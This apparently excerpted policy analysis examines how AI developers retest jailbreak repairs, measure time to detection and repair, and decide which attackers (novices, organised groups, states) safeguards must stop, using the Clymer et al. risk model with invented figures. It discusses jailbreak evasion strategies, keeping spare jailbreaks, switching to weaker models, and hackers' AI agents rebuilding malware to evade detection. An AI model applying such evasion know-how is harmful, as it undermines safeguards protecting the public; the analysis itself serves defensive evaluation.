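Blocking the reported prompt is the easy part of a repair. Anthropic's figure of over 99% covers only the specific technique in Amazon's report, not versions rewritten by someone who knows why the original worked. A retest should therefore give a specialist several days to adapt the technique, and then combine the best variants with other open findings. It should also measure how many more innocent users the repair blocks, because a developer can stop almost any jailbreak by refusing a whole subject.

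The retest should check where a blocked request goes next and what the user gets back. When Fable's classifier blocks a request, the service sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If Opus answers, the user may still get much of what Amazon's researchers got. This fits Anthropic's view that the behaviour was harmless, but for a more dangerous technique it would be a serious flaw in the repair.

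Other developers may have the same weakness. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities since March 2025, according to the Forum's *Publications*. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, the Forum listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list did not include SpaceXAI or the Chinese developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. They also point out that current bounty agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to tell a second company about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models.

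After the Fable episode, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for independent testing. That should help officials judge the next case. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that safeguards differ widely between models, so these commitments do less to stop a group from moving to another provider.

### Time to repair as a test result

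Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that a clearinghouse publish the time each developer takes to fix a jailbreak. Red teams could measure this too, and should report it alongside the time or money they needed to find the jailbreak. Repairs will always be necessary. Resilient Cyber describes a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt.

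The report on a test should give separate dates for when the weakness was first used successfully, when the developer learned of it, when a measure first limited the damage, and when a repair passed a retest. A single response time wouldn't adequately describe the Fable episode, because users lost access about a day after Amazon's call but didn't get the improved classifier until 20 days after the call. Anthropic now promises to begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. If response time were measured from that confirmation, a developer that took a week to confirm the severity would still look fast.

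When a group keeps its technique secret, the longest delay in repairing the weakness is likely to come before the developer knows it exists. If 15 people share a jailbreak and each gets ten useful answers a day, the group gets 150 a day.

| Situation | Days until the developer learns of it | Days to repair | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reports the jailbreak on the first day | 0 | 3 | 450 |
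| The group keeps it secret | 40 | 3 | 6,450 |
| Secret, with faster repair | 40 | 1 | 6,150 |
| Secret, with faster detection | 20 | 3 | 3,450 |

Cutting the repair time from three days to one barely helps against the secretive group, while halving the time to detection prevents almost half of the answers the group would otherwise get. Evaluators should therefore run the test in two ways. In one, the red team reports its jailbreak at once, which measures the repair alone. In the other, the team uses the jailbreak quietly until the developer notices, as a real group would.

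The second test should continue after the repair, to see how long the team needs to find a replacement. If each jailbreak lasts 43 days and the next takes seven days to find, the group has a working jailbreak 86% of the time. If the developer detects and repairs each one in seven days, that share falls to 50%. A group that saved a spare jailbreak before the first one failed would lose no time, so the red team should be allowed to keep spares too.

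## Deciding which adversaries a safeguard must stop

A developer can justify releasing a model by arguing either that it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm or that safeguards stop people from misusing it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes safety cases of both kinds. Which argument works depends on the attacker, because a model that could teach a novice a lot may offer a virologist little. Someone therefore has to decide which attackers to consider before test results can support a decision to release, restrict or withdraw a model.

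### From hours of evasion to a release decision

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues turns red-team results into such a decision. The developer first sets a limit on the expected harm that a release may add, such as a number of deaths a year. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that a threshold of this sort makes decisions about release and access more transparent. The estimate then takes five steps:

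1. Threat experts estimate the risk if the developer never releases the model. They need the number of attempts a year, how long attackers persist, how the chance of success grows with time, and the damage from a success.
2. They estimate how much sooner attackers would succeed with an unprotected version of the model, using tests of what it can do.
3. Red-teamers try to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). The developer plots each person's answered requests against the hours they spent, and extends the curve beyond the end of the test.
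4. The developer adds those hours to the attacker's schedule and recalculates the chance of success.
5. It subtracts the risk without the model from the risk with the protected model. If the difference exceeds the limit, it doesn't release the model.

The calculation in step 4 is

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the chance of success with the unprotected model, and p_post is the chance with the protected one. r is the number of answers the attacker has obtained, Q is the number they would get per day from the unprotected model, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r answers past the safeguards.

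Suppose a novice needs 90 answers and can use three a day, so the project takes 30 days with an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success. If 20% of novices would persist for 30 days but only 2% for 90, the safeguards stop nine-tenths of those who would have persisted with an unprotected model. But if someone can find a universal jailbreak in ten days and then use it to get every answer, the project takes 40 days, and far fewer novices give up.

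The developer keeps updating the estimate after release. The red team, which can include bounty participants, continues looking for weaknesses for months and searches social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as real attackers would. If the results show that the risk is about to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

A month is enough in the simulation described earlier because a novice's project takes months. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. A group that had finished its laboratory work and lacked only one answer could cause harm that quickly. A group might also wait for a new jailbreak before starting, whereas the simulation assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change when attempts begin.

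The safety case also claims that the safeguards will stay on, partly because nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove them. That is reasonable for a lone novice, but less so for a group, which can send one member to apply for a job with a vendor while the others carry on with the project. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an internal setting had switched off blocking and logging for contractors' conversations. Anthropic says an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026.

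Developers have often based release decisions on doubts about a model's abilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds develop weapons. It called the decision precautionary.

### Adding a few groups to the population

Several assumptions in the model hold only for people who work alone. It measures attackers' effort only in time, but a group also uses up money and accounts, and 15 people can do 210 person-days of work in two weeks. In the model, attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. A group with an expert could instead ask only about the steps it can't do, or switch to a route that the safeguards cover less well.

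The model also treats attempts as independent. Expected harm is a sum over attempts, so it stays the same if several attempts happen to succeed or fail together. But it does change if one attempt alters the odds of another, for example because a group sells its jailbreak.

The red-team curves need the most work. Suppose three testers need 5, 20 and 80 hours to get the same request answered. The average is 35 hours, but a group with all three people would have the answer after 5 hours. For groups, the developer should use a curve measured on a team that worked together.

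The simplest way to include groups is to estimate the added harm separately for each type of attacker and then add up the results. For each type,

added harm = a × g × u × D

where a is the number of attempts a year, g is the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, u is how much the model raises their chance of success, and D is the damage from a success. All the figures in the table are invented.

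| | Lone novices | Organised groups |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (a) | 200 | 0.5, or one every two years |
| Share who get past the safeguards (g) | 1% | 80% |
| Rise in the chance of success (u) | 0.5 percentage points, from almost zero | 5 percentage points, from 5% to 10% |
| Deaths per success (D) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Added deaths a year without safeguards | 1,000 | 250 |
| Added deaths a year with safeguards | 10 | 200 |

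In this example, the safeguards prevent 83% of the added deaths, mostly by stopping novices. Groups' share of the harm therefore rises from 20% to 95%, even though they make only about one attempt in 400. Further progress against novices would prevent few additional deaths. Cutting the share of novices who get through from 1% to 0.1% would prevent nine deaths a year, while cutting the share of groups that get through from 80% to 70% would prevent 25.

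The choice of attackers can also reverse the decision to release a model. If the limit is 50 deaths a year, a safety case that covers only novices would justify release, but one that also covers groups would not. To get below the limit, the developer would have to keep out 84% of groups instead of 20%. To show this with 95% confidence from failed attempts alone, testers would have to put in about 17 times a group's effort. For the specialised cell described earlier, their time would cost more than $4 million. The developer could also restrict the most dangerous abilities to vetted users, much as Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers.

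Most of the inputs are guesses. Red teams can measure the hours needed to evade safeguards, and trials can measure some of the uplift, but experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the attackers' patience and the damage. They can't quickly correct these estimates using the historical record, because even in the example the model causes only one extra successful attack by a group every 50 years.

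Plausible changes to the guesses greatly change the results. If groups try once every 20 years and the model raises their chance of success by half a percentage point, groups add two deaths a year instead of 200. The novices' figure is just as uncertain. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on the idea that attackers lack tacit knowledge. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. If a novice's chance of success with the model were 5% instead of 0.5%, novices would add 100 deaths a year.

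Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more helpful than no model. They also warn that a developer who makes every guess cautious may end up "crying wolf". The developer would do better to publish a range and say which input would change the decision.

### Do experts gain enough to matter?

One side of the dispute over scope would design safeguards mainly to stop attackers with low or medium resources, the group that Google DeepMind's policy names. States gain less from a model because they have their own experts, and novices are far more numerous. Safeguards strict enough to stop a state would also block many real scientists.

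Policies on hacking mostly take this approach. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds that developers' thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups. It suggests that these groups may get less immediate value from AI and be more attentive to international norms, but acknowledges that they may be able to do the most harm.

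In the example, this approach works only if the model raises an expert group's chance of success by less than a quarter of a percentage point. At that gain, with everything else the same, groups add ten deaths a year, as many as novices do. At a gain of 0.1 percentage points, they add four. A state might cause more deaths per success than the group in the table, and then an even smaller gain would matter.

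The other side holds that models now help experts too. The best evidence comes from hacking. In its September report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation, consistent with public reporting on the group known as Midnight Blizzard. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. These hackers were already skilled and mainly gained speed, which matters a lot when defenders rely on slowing attackers down. Faster computer work may matter less to a weapons programme if it spends most of its time on laboratory work.

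Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could substantially help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model concluded that it could not. In one trial, people with access to the model did about twice as well on creative biology tasks as those without, but experts did not broadly agree that any single plan was likely to succeed. In another, the model made critical errors that left protocols unworkable. The automated tests could not rule anything out because they had become too easy for the model.

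Anthropic said the conclusion was less clear than it would like, and that ruling out the threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". It also admitted that it had a limited understanding of the threat actors, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. This uncertainty weakens the claim that developers can safely leave out state programmes, though it doesn't show that those programmes gained anything from Opus 4.6.

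Anthropic's argument in effect relied on safeguards to stop people with modest resources, and on the model's limits to stop state programmes. If Anthropic was wrong about those limits, the only remaining barrier to a state programme was a set of safeguards designed mainly for weaker attackers.

The evidence for a newer model has similar gaps. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably can't replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. But Anthropic's conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons, and the company disclosed no independent check of that conclusion. The reviewers also estimate that human participants on one automated task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the comparison may understate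 what the model can do.

Outside experts also disagree about what the known cases show. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the September report before publication, read it as showing state-sponsored weapons developers using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic's account of the chikungunya research is more cautious.

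Groups between the novice and the state are probably the hardest to rule out. A novice lacks so many skills that safeguards often only need to cause delay, while a state can usually recruit or train the specialists it lacks. A group of 15 with $500,000 might lack only one specialist. It could gain a great deal from a model that fills that gap, and it has the people and accounts to get past safeguards built for novices. Anthropic now defines its threshold for novel weapons similarly, as a model that does work a team would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to do.

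Ordinary uplift trials may not show whether a model can replace a specialist the group lacks, because they usually compare people with similar backgrounds. Evaluators could instead assemble small teams that each lack one necessary specialist, give half the teams the model without safeguards, and set them all a harmless task about as difficult as the harmful one. If the model reliably replaces the missing specialist, the safeguard should have to stop groups like these, even if the model offers little to a complete team.

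### Would the group simply use another model?

A capable group can respond to strong safeguards by switching to an open-weight model or to a hosted one with weaker safeguards. Suppose the group in the table had an 8% chance of success with the best open-weight model. Perfect safeguards on the new model would then lower the group's chance from 10% to 8%, not to 5%, and would prevent at most 100 deaths a year instead of 250.

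The harm a developer reports therefore depends on the comparison. Anthropic's system card compares its models with the tools available in 2023, which would count the full rise from 5% to 10%. A comparison with today's alternatives counts only the last two percentage points. This narrower comparison is better for deciding what one company's safeguards can achieve, but it's a dangerous basis for releasing models. Five companies could each truthfully show that their model adds almost nothing to what the other four models provide, even though the five together had doubled the group's chance of success.

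Anthropic has some rules against this. It promises to acknowledge significant risks even when its own contribution is small. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the risk report.

The objection also depends on how far the alternatives lag. Zhang cites a 2025 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. The gap can be much smaller for a particular skill. Zhang also cites August 2025 tests in which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting.

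Even a short gap between the best closed models and open-weight models can stop some groups. The specialised cell has four months, so it runs out of time if open-weight models take six months to catch up. If the gap for the skill it needs is only three months, the cell can wait and still have a month to work. The poor group of experts has a year, so it can wait in either case. Safeguards on the best closed models mostly delay patient groups, and the delay is valuable only if defenders use it, for example to fix software flaws that the new models can find.

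Copying can shorten the gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese labs that Anthropic accuses of copying its models. Both companies publish open-weight models, so a developer that fails to prevent copying may also improve the models a weapons group can later download.

Switching models is also harder for some groups than others. A group needs hardware to run a large model itself and engineers to rebuild its tools. Switching was easy for the platform behind the chikungunya research, which already had a fallback model, but its quick return to Claude after a ban suggests the fallback wasn't a full replacement.

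Apart from one case of copying, all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This could be because stronger safeguards on Fable push attackers towards less capable models, but Fable was available for only about two of the nine months covered.

Common minimum standards are the best defence against groups that switch between hosted models. Suppose four models are good enough for a group's task, and breaking their safeguards costs $200,000, $50,000, $500 and $300. The group will pay $300. Doubling the cost of breaking the strongest model's safeguards would not change that, while raising the cost for the two weakest models to $50,000 would make the attack more than 160 times as expensive. FAR.AI's results suggest that differences between real models are also large.

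Anthropic uses similar reasoning to explain why its own plans are less demanding than what it recommends for the industry. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses, but it recommends that the whole industry make reliable jailbreaks unlikely even for well-resourced and well-staffed attackers. It says it can't promise this alone, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary. The problem is real, but every developer could give the same reason for waiting, so a standard that binds all of them would be much more useful than separate promises.

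A standard for hosted models can't stop a group from running a model on its own computers. Developers can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it, so they have to consider in advance every attacker who might use it for years afterwards. According to Zhang, government bodies recognise that limiting open-weight releases is one of the strongest safeguards, but there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to do it.

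A developer can find out which side is right about a particular group by adding a third arm to the trial with incomplete teams. One set of teams would work without AI, another with the best open-weight model, and the third with the new model without safeguards. If teams using the new model do much better than those using the open-weight one, the group belongs in scope, and safeguards that keep it out for even a few months may be worthwhile. If they do equally well, the substitution objection holds for that task and group, and the developer should concentrate on people who can't easily switch models. The answer may change with the next open-weight release, so the developer would need to repeat the trial. For groups that can switch, Clymer and colleagues' model suggests other defences, such as hardening critical infrastructure, which reduce the harm whichever AI model the attacker uses.
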